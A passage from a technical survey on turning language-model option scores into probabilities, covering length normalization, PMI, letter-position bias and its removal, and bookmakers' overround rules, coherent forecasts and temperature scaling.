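Holtzman and colleagues tested these scores on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, without showing the models the options. They did not test the average per byte. Depending on the model, PMI was the most accurate score, or tied for it, on between 62.5% and 87% of the sets. No score was best everywhere, as these accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model show:

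| Questions | Summed | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

They suggest that HellaSwag's wrong options are mostly on topic but internally odd, so an answer's plausibility as text is useful evidence there, and PMI divides it out. ARC-Easy has many stock answers, which favours phrases that are likely even without the question. They also suggest that averaging per token works because tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency. An answer's length in tokens may then be a crude estimate of how improbable it is without the question, which would make the average a rough substitute for PMI.

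To test whether competition between synonyms lowers the accuracy of raw probabilities, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. They used each option as a prompt and had the model score the same sentence after each one, so synonyms couldn't compete. If competition had been the problem, the accuracy of the raw probabilities should have risen. It rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the primary cause of the raw scores' weakness, but these results only weakly support that conclusion.

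Showing the model the options also reduces competition, but accuracy does not rise for every model. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the probability on the options and the accuracy on MMLU across prompt formats and numbers of worked examples. The rank correlation between the two was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions, but −0.84 for GPT-3 curie, which was only pretrained. PMI always raised accuracy when the prompt left out the options, but when the prompt included them, it generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend PMI without visible options for purely pretrained models, and lettered options without any such correction for instruction-tuned ones.

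### Lettered options

Scoring each option's letter instead of its text avoids the problems of length and wording, because every letter is a single token and the model never has to write out the answer. Robinson and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 datasets using Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code. Scoring letters was more accurate by an average of 8.3 percentage points with no worked examples, 12.2 with one and 9.7 with several. The comparison gave answer text an advantage, because for each dataset they used whichever of three text scores (summed, length-normalized or divided by the probability without the question) did best on the test set.

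They also corrupted the text of the options. Randomly changing the case of letters lowered accuracy by 12.4 points on average with string scores, but by only 1.3 with letter scores. Adding stray spaces lowered it by 10.3 and 0.5 points respectively. The string scores evidently depended on how an option was typed as well as on whether it was correct.

Letters help only a model that can connect them to the answers. On OpenBookQA, Codex scored 83.0% with letters and at most 65.6% with answer strings, but the original GPT-3 scored 41.4% with letters and up to 57.4% with answer strings. In one example, GPT-3 chose A when A was pizza, and chose A again after Robinson and colleagues reversed the list, making A French beans.

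*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of bias in 20 models. On 1,000 MMLU questions with the right answers spread evenly over the letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on the full benchmark was 53.1%, but it rose to 68.2% with every right answer moved to A and fell to 41.2% with every right answer moved to D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy ranged from 60.9% with the right answers at D to 74.2% with them at C.

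The bias could come from a preference for a letter or for a place in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option or the last. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the spread in accuracy across letters barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.1 points. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the spread fell to 1.0. Most of this model's bias therefore came from the letters, but some other models still had a substantial bias without them.

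### Estimating and removing a letter preference

One way to estimate a preference is to ask a question with no content. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced contextual calibration, which replaces the input with "N/A", "[MASK]" or an empty string and averages the model's answers. *RBCorr* (2026) explains that the correction is equivalent to dividing each probability by its content-free average:

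$$q_i \propto \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{N/A}}}$$

Suppose a model labels "N/A" positive with probability 0.7 and negative with probability 0.3, and labels a film review positive with probability 0.6 and negative with probability 0.4. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.86 and 1.33, which become 0.39 and 0.61 when rescaled to sum to 1, so the review now counts as negative. "Calibration" here means something like zeroing a scale before weighing something. The method does not check the probabilities against observed frequencies.

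The method assumes that a meaningless input should make all the labels equally likely. *LAMPO* (2024) objects that this fails when one label is "neutral" or "non-hate", since "N/A" is neutral and contains no hate. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) report that when the task is to judge whether one text supports another, putting "N/A" in place of both texts biases the model towards "yes", perhaps because the two match. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) replace "N/A" with random words from the dataset, but Zhou and colleagues found that this also failed on one such task.

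Reordering the options avoids the need for a meaningless input. If a question has $n$ options, a researcher can ask it $n$ times, moving every option along one place each time, so that each answer appears once at every letter. The simplest correction averages each answer's probability over the $n$ orders. It costs $n$ times as much as asking once, so Zheng and colleagues devised a cheaper method, PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation). They assume that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a preference for the letter multiplied by a belief about the answer it labels:

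$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter } i) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter } i) \times P_{\text{debiased}}(\text{answer at } i)$$

PriDe averages each letter's log-probability over orderings that place every answer at every letter once. The answers then contribute equally to each average, so any difference between the averages comes from the model's preference for certain letters. PriDe estimates this preference from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divides the letter probabilities on the remaining questions by it.

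Suppose there are two answers, X and Y, and the model's credence in X is 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1). The model also favours the letter A over B by a factor of 4. When X is at A, its odds are 16 to 1 and its probability is 0.94. When X is at B, the letter preference cancels the 4 to 1 odds and X's probability is 0.50. These two probabilities average 0.72, which is below the credence. PriDe estimates the letter preference as 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. When X is at A, dividing the probabilities of X and Y (0.94 and 0.06) by these estimates and rescaling them to sum to 1 recovers the credence of 0.80.

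So averaging can make probabilities too flat even when it removes the bias completely. Zheng and colleagues observed this flattening in practice and compared the average to a mixture of different experts. A third method, which multiplies an answer's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order, can make probabilities too extreme. In the example, it gives X 0.94 because it counts the model's underlying probability twice. Taking the square root of each product before rescaling would give 0.80. All three methods choose X, so comparing their accuracy wouldn't reveal these differences.

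PriDe assumes that a model's letter preference is the same in every order of the options, and applying one average preference to all questions also assumes that it doesn't vary between them. If both assumptions held exactly, removing the preference would make the model choose the same answer in every order, apart from ties. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested this with 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. On questions with at least three options, PriDe narrowed the average accuracy gap between the best and worst placement of the right answers from 16.7 to 9.6 percentage points. But the chosen answer still changed with the order on almost the same share of questions. Multiplying the probabilities from opposite orders narrowed the gap to 8.2 points and reduced that share by about a third.

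That stability came partly from the model settling on wrong answers. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. Ok and colleagues also found that answers changed mostly when the top two options had similar probabilities. Sensitivity to order therefore partly reflects the model's uncertainty, and a method that removes it may remove useful information.

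### Which biases remain in current models

Ok and colleagues also asked three recent OpenAI models MMLU questions with the options in four different orders, and compared the effect of reordering the options with that of repeating the question unchanged.

| Model | Answer changes across the four orders | Two calls disagree, same order | Two calls disagree, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
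| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

For Sol and Terra, the order of the options has little or no effect beyond the randomness of the model's replies. For Luna, it adds about four points. None of the three strongly favored particular letters, so dividing by an estimated preference would help little.

Even small position preferences are detectable in large samples. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) put five options in random order and recorded 29,580 answers from Claude in scenarios about escalation. Claude chose the option in position A 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from an unbiased model. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), models picked among candidate answers to questions about videos. The small model Phi-3.5 chose A 4.3 percentage points too often and the last of six options 7.5 points too rarely. GPT-5.6 Sol did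 not clearly favor A, but it still chose the last option slightly too rarely.

Position bias can change many individual answers while barely changing the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the options in a social bias test that let the model decline to judge by choosing "unknown". Using a single fixed order misstated the overall rate of declining by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the questions switched between a judgement and "unknown" depending on the order. The 7.8% figure matters more when testing whether a model admits uncertainty on particular questions.

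Reordering can't remove clues in the options themselves, so an option can still score highly because it looks like a right answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three models on 400 legal questions, showing them only the options and putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. Averaging over positions gave success rates within 0.022 of those from the original order, so the models' success without the question didn't come from position.

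The length and wording of options matter less for the newest commercial models, mainly because evaluators rarely use these models' probabilities to score the options. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses length-normalized scores for open-weight models but has closed models write their answers, because the closed models' token probabilities are unavailable. *Global PIQA* (2025) uses scores averaged per byte for models that have only been pretrained and written answers for instruction-tuned ones.

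For small and partly trained models, the choice of score can still reverse a conclusion. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. They asked SmolLM2-1.7B to choose between true and made-up answers to 2,000 questions, before and after reducing it to 4 bits. Its accuracy rose by 9.8 points when they scored each answer string by its average log-probability, and by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, when they used the sum. Accuracy fell by 13.6 points when the model chose between lettered options, or by 7.3 after averaging over two orders of the options.

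*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a comparison of training data using six Norwegian models. Two reasonable evaluation set-ups, which differed in the score and several other choices, ranked the models in largely opposite orders, and the dataset that came first under one came last under the other.

### Whether a corrected score is a probability

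The main objection to these corrections is that researchers mostly chose them to raise accuracy, which depends only on the top answer. GPT-3's developers divided each answer's probability by its probability without the question on only three datasets, and EleutherAI notes that the only justification given was better performance. *DCAD-2000* (2025) advises calculating accuracy with both per-character and per-token averages and taking the higher result, which amounts to choosing the correction after seeing the correct answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that this freedom to choose can lead to overstated results. Corrections also don't always raise accuracy. *Evalita-LLM* (2025) found that averaging per byte lowered most models' accuracy on some Italian prompts.

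Qian and colleagues chose among scores by other criteria, such as whether results improve steadily during training, and found that averaging per character was usually the best choice. Like a per-token average, a probability divided by a prior is not a probability. They point out that it can exceed 1, and in the bath example the ratio for "Whirlpool bath" is 100.

Making the ratios sum to 1 doesn't fully solve this. By Bayes' theorem,

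$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)},$$

and $P(x)$ is the same for every option. The ratio therefore measures how strongly the question favours each answer. Dividing the ratios by their total gives the probabilities that would be right if every option had been equally likely before the question.

Suppose a question describes a patient with a cough, and the options are a cold and tuberculosis. The model gives them scores of 0.30 and 0.012 with the question, and 0.20 and 0.002 without it. Dividing each option's first score by its second gives ratios of 1.5 and 6, so tuberculosis gets a probability of 0.80, compared with 0.04 without the correction. If "a cold" scores higher without the question only because the phrase is common, the correction should remove that difference. If it scores higher because colds are common, the correction discards information that is useful for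 the diagnosis. Division can't distinguish these cases because it removes the prior probability of the meaning together with the effect of the wording.

The best reply is that equal starting chances are often reasonable in a test. An examiner chooses wrong options to be plausible, so how common an answer is in general may tell us little about whether it is right here. The argument is strongest for letters, because if the examiner shuffles the options, the letter gives no information about which answer is right, and removing the model's preference for a letter loses nothing useful. It is weaker for answer text, as the stock answers in ARC-Easy suggest. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that PMI unfairly penalises an answer that is right for many different questions, because such an answer has a high probability before any question is asked.

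There is less evidence about calibration than about accuracy, and it gives little reason to treat length-normalized scores as probabilities. Suppose two options each have 10 tokens and 40 bytes, and the model gives one 1,000 times the probability of the other. When the scores are converted to probabilities, the likelier option gets 0.999 from the summed score, 0.67 from the average per token and 0.54 from the average per byte. All three choose the same answer, but the averages make the model look less confident as the options get longer. Averaging in effect applies a temperature equal to the length, which may not be the temperature that makes the probabilities match the model's accuracy.

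Abbas and colleagues converted average log-probabilities in this way to measure calibration error in eight small models. Because the error depends on the normalization, they compared errors only between versions of the same model. They traced the two largest increases in error after quantization to a shift in the models' preference for one answer label. This gives some support to removing label preferences before measuring calibration, since they can be mistaken for a failure to judge confidence.

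## Taking more from unlikely options: the bookmakers' rules

When unlikely answers' scores are proportionally more inflated than likely ones', a conversion should reduce them by a larger proportion. People who study betting have devised several rules that do this, each based on a different explanation of why the probabilities implied by bookmakers' odds add up to more than one.

### Why betting odds add up to more than 1

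Decimal odds are the amount a bookmaker pays per unit staked if the bet wins, including the returned stake. Odds of 4 would be fair for an outcome with a probability of 1/4, since bettors would on average get back what they staked. The inverse of fair odds is therefore the outcome's probability. Bookmakers offer lower odds than this to make a profit, so the inverse of their odds is higher than the probability.

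Lindstrøm's *implied*, a package for the programming language R, collects the main conversion rules. Its guide on the R Project website includes a football match with odds of 2.05 for a home win, 3.20 for a draw and 3.80 for an away win. The inverses of these odds are 0.488, 0.313 and 0.263, which total 1.063. A bettor who staked those amounts on the three results would pay 1.063 and get back 1 whatever happened, losing 0.063, which is called the overround.

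Removing the overround is the same arithmetic problem as converting option scores that total more than 1. In both cases, numbers $s_i$ with total $R$ have to become probabilities $q_i$ with total 1. Only the cause and size of the excess differ. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, looked at eight bookmakers' odds on 6,473 English football matches and found that most overrounds were between 0.05 and 0.15. In the running example, the scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20 total 2.0, so the excess is 1.0.

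The choice of rule hardly matters when the overround is small. In the football match, the proportional rule gives a home win a probability of 0.459, and the power rule gives it 0.467. Vovk and Zhdanov point out that probabilities estimated from odds become less precise as the overround grows. Language models' totals are often far beyond the range in which bettors use these rules.

A bet on outcome $i$ returns $q_i/s_i$ per unit staked on average. The proportional rule divides by the total, which makes this return $1/R$ for every outcome. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) explains that the rule therefore assumes bettors lose the same share of their money on every outcome. This contradicts favourite-longshot bias, the tendency for bets on outsiders to lose more.

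### The additive rule

The additive rule subtracts an equal part of the excess from each of the $n$ scores:

$$q_i = s_i - \frac{R-1}{n}$$

Matter of Stats' *Bookmaker Overround* derives the rule of subtracting the same amount from each inverse odds by assuming a bookmaker who wants equal protection against misjudging every outcome. If the bookmaker thinks a team has a 60% chance but wants to avoid an expected loss even if the chance is really 65%, the inverse odds should be 0.65. Adding the same allowance $e$ to the probability of each of $n$ outcomes gives an overround of $ne$, and subtracting $e$ from each inverse recovers the probabilities. This explains why overrounds tend to grow with the number of outcomes.

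For a language model, the corresponding assumption is that asking about an answer raises its score by a fixed amount, regardless of how likely the answer is under the model. Adding a fixed amount, unlike multiplying by a shared factor, can raise a score from nearly 0 to a substantial value. But the full amount can't always be added to the score of a likely answer, because no score can exceed 1.

The rule can also produce negative probabilities. In the running example, it subtracts 0.25 from every score, which leaves D at −0.05. Negative values are more common with many options, since some scores will usually be below the amount subtracted.

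### The power rule

The power rule raises every score to the same exponent $k$, chosen so that

$$q_i = s_i^{\,k}, \qquad \sum_i s_i^{\,k} = 1$$

Stephen Clarke, Stephanie Kovalchik and Martin Ingram, who published a comparison of these rules in 2017, justify this one with a condition about double bets. A double wins only if two independent events both happen. The bookmaker stakes the payout from the first event on the second, so the odds multiply. For example, single bets at odds of 2 and 3 make a double at odds of 6.

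Let $f(p)$ be the inverse odds that a bookmaker offers on an event with probability $p$. If a double should have the same price as a single bet with the same chance of winning, then

$$f(pq) = f(p)\,f(q)$$

for any two probabilities $p$ and $q$. The only continuous increasing functions that satisfy this are powers, $f(p) = p^a$ with $a$ above 0. Inverse odds higher than the probability require $a$ to be below 1, and solving for $p$ gives the rule with $k = 1/a$. A constant factor fails the condition. If every single bet's inverse odds were 1.1 times its probability, those of a double would be 1.21 times its probability.

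No formula gives $k$ directly, but the sum falls steadily as $k$ rises, so a computer can find the right value of $k$ by trial. In the running example, the sum is 1.30 when $k$ is 2 and 0.98 when $k$ is 3, and it reaches 1 when $k$ is about 2.92.

The idea predates Clarke and colleagues' paper. Vovk and Zhdanov used the proportional rule in the 2007 version of their study but switched in the 2009 version to a power of the odds, which they credit to Victor Khutsishvili.

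The derivation assumes that a bookmaker uses one function $f$ for everything, so $k$ should be the same in all its markets. In practice, users fit a new exponent to each market. Goto and colleagues tested the assumption by fitting one exponent per bookmaker to 90,014 football matches. The inverse odds raised to these exponents summed to between 0.95 and 0.98 on average instead of 1, so a power alone didn't fully describe the relationship.

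A researcher could run a similar test on a language model by asking it whether the answers to two unrelated questions are both right, then checking whether the score equals the product of the two separate scores. If it doesn't, the double-bet argument is no reason to use the power rule on that model.

### The odds-ratio rule

The odds-ratio rule divides the odds of every option by one constant $c$. These are the odds in favour, such as 9 for a score of 0.90, and not a bookmaker's odds:

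$$\frac{q_i}{1-q_i} = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}, \qquad q_i = \frac{s_i}{s_i + c\,(1-s_i)}$$

The R Project's guide credits the rule to a 2015 article by Keith Cheung. A winning bet at fair odds earns a profit of $(1-q_i)/q_i$ per unit staked, and the rule assumes that the bookmaker pays the same fraction of that profit, $1/c$, on every outcome. In the running example $c$ is 5.00, so the bookmaker would pay only a fifth of the fair profit.

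This rule also matches how a model produces yes/no scores. With softmax taken over only "true" and "false", the odds of "true" are $e^{z_T - z_F}$, where $z_T$ and $z_F$ are the two logits. Suppose the prompt's wording adds the same amount $b$ to $z_T - z_F$ for every answer. This multiplies every answer's odds by $e^b$, and dividing by $c = e^b$ reverses it exactly. For the running example, $b$ would be about 1.61.

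The odds-ratio rule is a more natural choice for P(True) than the proportional rule, because a constant shift in the logits can never push a score above 1. But the rule assumes the same shift for all the rival answers. A model that overrates some wrong answers more than others would violate this assumption, as well as the assumption of a shared factor.

### Shin's rule

In the early 1990s, the economist Hyun Song Shin proposed a model in which some bettors already know who will win. The bookmaker loses the most to these bettors when an outsider wins, because a winning bet on an outsider pays the most per unit staked. The bookmaker therefore cuts the odds on outsiders most.

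Let $z$ be the share of all money that comes from these informed bettors. The other bettors spread their money in proportion to the true probabilities $q_i$, which the bookmaker also knows. If outcome $i$ wins, the winning stakes are $z + (1-z)q_i$ for each unit staked overall, and the bookmaker pays them at odds of $1/s_i$. The expected payout is

$$\sum_i q_i\,\frac{z + (1-z)\,q_i}{s_i}$$

For a given total $R$, this is smallest when each $s_i$ is proportional to the square root of $z q_i + (1-z)q_i^2$. If competition also forces the bookmaker to break even on average, the expected payout equals the 1 unit staked, which gives

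$$\frac{s_i^2}{R} = z\,q_i + (1-z)\,q_i^2$$

This is a quadratic equation in $q_i$. Its positive solution is the formula that Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2018), in *Combining historical data and bookmakers'odds in modelling football scores*, use for football odds:

$$q_i = \frac{\sqrt{z^2 + 4(1-z)\,s_i^2/R}\;-\;z}{2(1-z)}$$

The remaining unknown is $z$. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 and rearranging gives

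$$z = \frac{\sum_i \sqrt{z^2 + 4(1-z)\,s_i^2/R}\;-\;2}{n-2}$$

The package's code, documented as *Implied probabilities from bookmaker odds*, starts with $z = 0$ on the right-hand side, calculates a new $z$, and repeats until the value stops changing. For the running example, this gives 0.414, then 0.411, and settles at 0.408. With two outcomes the denominator is zero, but Shin's rule then gives the same probabilities as the additive rule.

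Egidi and colleagues compared Shin's rule with division on ten seasons of Spanish league odds from seven bookmakers. Shin's rule tended to give lower probabilities to draws and higher probabilities to likely wins than division did, as expected of a correction for favourite-longshot bias.

Goto and colleagues argue that if Shin's model were right, markets with smaller overrounds would have fewer informed bettors and so less accurate odds, but they found no significant correlation between overround and accuracy. This isn't strong evidence against the model, because Shin's bookmaker knows the probabilities before anybody bets, so the odds can be accurate without informed bettors.

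The larger difficulty is that a language model has no bettors. A $z$ of 0.408 would mean that 41% of the money came from people who already knew the answer, whereas the figure for the guide's three football matches is between 1% and 3%. Researchers can still use the formula to reduce low scores by a larger proportion than high ones, but Shin's argument gives them no reason to prefer its curve to another.

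### The equal-confidence rule

Goto and colleagues propose their own rule, based on a bookmaker who wants the same profit whatever happens. The money bet on each outcome must then be proportional to its inverse odds, because an outcome with a larger payout per unit must have fewer units bet on it. They then treat the inverse odds $s_i$ as an estimated proportion. Its standard error, the typical size of the error from a limited sample, is $\sqrt{s_i(1-s_i)/N_i}$, where $N_i$ is the number of bets. If $N_i$ is proportional to $s_i$, the standard error is proportional to $\sqrt{1-s_i}$.

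The rule lowers every score by the same number of these standard errors, so that the bookmaker is equally confident of a profit on each outcome:

$$q_i = s_i - t\sqrt{1-s_i}, \qquad t = \frac{R-1}{\sum_j \sqrt{1-s_j}}$$

It subtracts more from unlikely outcomes than from likely ones in absolute terms, so it produces negative values even more easily than the additive rule. When that happens, Goto and colleagues use the proportional rule for the whole market instead, which they needed to do in less than 0.1% of their football matches.

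For option scores, the fallback to the proportional rule would be common, and it can cause sudden jumps. Scores of 0.90, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10 give the top answer a probability of 0.87. If the last score falls to 0.08, its converted value becomes negative, and the fallback lowers the top answer's probability to 0.70, even though the only change was a slightly lower score for a rival.

### The rules compared

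Clarke and colleagues illustrate the differences with a six-runner race whose inverse odds total 1.25. The probabilities below use the guide's rounded inverse odds.

| Inverse odds | Proportional | Shin | Odds-ratio | Power | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.870 | 0.696 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.826 | 0.828 |
| 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.147 | 0.118 | 0.109 | 0.158 |
| 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
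| 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.005 | −0.022 |
| 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.002 | −0.032 |

Under the proportional rule, a bet on any runner loses 20% on average. Under the power rule, a bet on the favourite loses about 5% on average and a bet on the last runner about 82%. The power and additive rules give the favourite almost the same probability, but the additive rule gives two outsiders negative probabilities. The equal-confidence rule would also give these two negative probabilities, so it uses the proportional values instead.

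In the running example, the excess is four times as large and the rules disagree much more:

| Rule | Fitted constant | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Proportional | divide by 2.00 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| Shin | $z$ = 0.408 | 0.552 | 0.306 | 0.097 | 0.046 |
| Odds-ratio | $c$ = 5.00 | 0.643 | 0.231 | 0.079 | 0.048 |
| Additive | subtract 0.25 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.050 | −0.050 |
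| Power | $k$ = 2.92 | 0.735 | 0.225 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| Equal-confidence, before fallback | $t$ = 0.373 | 0.782 | 0.364 | −0.012 | −0.134 |

All the rules keep the options in the same order, so they have the same accuracy on the top answer. Leaving out the equal-confidence row, which falls back to 0.45, A's probability still ranges from 0.45 to about 0.74. A system that passes a case to a human whenever its confidence is below 0.60 would pass this one on under the proportional and Shin's rules, but not under the others.

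The power and odds-ratio rules leave a score of exactly 1 unchanged, because 1 raised to any power is 1 and a probability of 1 has infinite odds. If a model gives 1.00 to two rival answers, as Qwen3-8B did in the question about the cello case, neither rule can bring the total down to 1. The proportional and additive rules still work. A researcher could first replace 1.00 with 0.99 or 0.999, but the result would depend on which number they chose.

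Bookmakers' totals are rarely below 1, and the package stops with an error if they are. Language models' totals can fall below 1, as the Qwen model's did in the three-label test by Li and colleagues. The power and odds-ratio rules still work in this case, with $k$ or $c$ below 1, and so does the additive rule, which adds an equal amount to each score. Shin's rule would require a negative share of informed bettors, which is meaningless.

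### The nearest coherent forecast

Another approach ignores how the excess arose and finds the coherent probabilities closest to the raw scores. It comes from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. *Proper scoring rules, dominated forecasts, and coherence* explains that he defended the laws of probability with two arguments, one about gambling and one about a squared penalty for inaccurate forecasts, and that both lead to the same definition of coherence.

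*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2009) extends the penalty argument to every continuous proper scoring rule. It proves that for any incoherent forecast of a set of events, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty whatever happens. If a forecast is coherent, every other forecast has a higher total penalty in at least one outcome.

The proof is easiest to picture with squared distance. When exactly one of four options is right, the possible truths are the points (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The coherent forecasts are all the weighted averages of these points, which form a solid shape with the possible truths at its corners. If a forecast lies outside this shape, moving it to the nearest point in the shape brings it closer to every corner. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a measure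 called a Bregman divergence, for which the same is true.

Minimizing squared distance gives the additive rule if no result is negative. Otherwise, the negative options are set to zero and the rule is applied again to the rest. For the running example, this gives 0.633, 0.333, 0.033 and 0. In Clarke's race, removing the two negative runners makes a third negative, so three outsiders get probability zero. If one of them won, log loss would be infinite.

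The next table lists the squared penalty, summed over the four options, for each possible right answer in the running example.

| Forecast | A is right | B is right | C is right | D is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.500 | 1.100 | 1.700 | 1.900 |
| Nearest by squared distance | 0.247 | 0.847 | 1.447 | 1.513 |
| Proportional | 0.425 | 0.725 | 1.025 | 1.125 |
| Shin | 0.306 | 0.798 | 1.216 | 1.317 |
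| Odds-ratio | 0.189 | 1.013 | 1.317 | 1.380 |
| Power | 0.122 | 1.142 | 1.533 | 1.574 |

The nearest forecast improves on the raw scores in every column by at least 0.253, the squared distance between the two. The proportional, Shin and odds-ratio forecasts also beat the raw scores in every column, but the power rule does worse than the raw scores if B is right. No converted forecast beats another in all four columns, as the theorem implies. The power rule is best if A is right and the proportional rule is best otherwise, so choosing between them requires an opinion about how likely A is, which the conversion was supposed to supply.

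The nearest forecast also depends on the measure of distance. A common alternative is relative entropy, which uses logarithms to measure how far one distribution is from another. Minimizing $\sum_i q_i \ln(q_i/s_i)$, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, makes $\ln(q_i/s_i)$ the same for every option, which is the proportional rule. The corresponding penalty is the shortened log loss plus the sum of all the scores. Adding the sum makes the penalty valid for raw scores. In the running example, dividing the scores by their sum lowers this penalty by 0.307 whichever answer is right.

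*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) instead treats each option as a separate yes/no event and adds up the relative entropies, including the terms for "no". This corresponds to ordinary log loss on every yes/no judgement, and for exclusive, exhaustive options it leads to the odds-ratio rule. The nearest forecast by relative entropy therefore gives A either 0.45 or 0.64, depending on whether the "no" terms are included.

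Hess and Levine also swap the roles of the raw and converted probabilities in the formula, which gives A about 0.51 in the running example. They show that the swapped version is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that makes the data most probable, when each score is the share of successes in its own series of independent trials. This version could suit a researcher who samples many "true" or "false" replies to each question, if the replies differ from the coherent probabilities only by chance. A persistent tendency to say "true" would break this assumption, and more samples wouldn't remove the bias.

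Four of the rules turn out to be nearest forecasts under some proper scoring rule. Each changes a particular function of the score by the same amount for every option:

| Rule | Function that changes by a constant | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, with negatives set to zero | $s$, for options that stay above zero | squared error |
| Proportional | $\ln s$ | $-\ln$ of the right answer's score, plus the total |
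| Odds-ratio | $\ln\dfrac{s}{1-s}$ | log loss on each yes/no judgement |
| Power | $-\ln(-\ln s)$ | no standard name |

Each of these rules has the guarantee under its own penalty, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. It also doesn't show that the nearest coherent forecast is the model's credence. If a prompt has greatly inflated the scores, the model's credences may be far from them, and a rule that moves the scores as little as possible will keep some of the distortion.

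One practical advantage of the approach over the bookmakers' formulas is that it works for overlapping options. If the running example's scores are for a birth in Europe, France, Germany and Paris, they are already coherent, so taking the nearest coherent forecast leaves them unchanged.

The rewording test for a shared factor can be adapted to the other rules using the functions in the table. For example, if two wordings inflate the same credences in the way the odds-ratio rule assumes, the differences between the options' log-odds should be the same for both wordings, rather than the ratios between their scores. A match wouldn't prove that the credences are right, since both wordings could share a bias towards particular answers.

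## Fitting the conversion to questions with known answers

The rules for removing an excess use only the scores for a single question. Suppose a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. These already sum to 1, so every rule that only corrects the total leaves them unchanged. If the model is right on just 70% of the questions where it gives these probabilities, 0.97 is far too high. But we can't tell this from the probabilities alone, because a model that was right 97% of the time could produce the same ones.

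On this view, the correction has to be based on outcomes. A researcher gives the model questions with known answers and chooses the conversion that works best on them.

### Temperature scaling

The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax to the options:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A researcher who can see only the probabilities can do the same thing. Since $p_i = e^{z_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum over the options, raising $p_i$ to the power $1/T$ gives $e^{z_i/T}/Z^{1/T}$. The denominator is the same for every option, so dividing by the total cancels it:

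$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, a temperature below 1 sharpens it, and $T=1$ gives the proportional rule. For any two options, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is divided by $T$. In the example, A is 97 times as likely as any other option. To give A 0.70 and each of the others 0.10, the ratio has to fall to 7, so $T$ is $\ln 97/\ln 7$, or about 2.35.

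With real questions, the distributions differ, and a researcher looks for the $T$ that minimizes the average of $-\ln q$ for the right answers. This loss is convex in $1/T$, so a simple search won't get stuck at a second-best value. At the best temperature,

$$\sum_n z_{n,\text{right}} = \sum_n \sum_j q_{n,j}\,z_{n,j}$$

where $n$ runs over the questions. The right-hand side is the total logit that the right answers would have on average if the converted probabilities were accurate. When a model is overconfident, its right answers have lower logits than this, and raising $T$ brings the two sides together.

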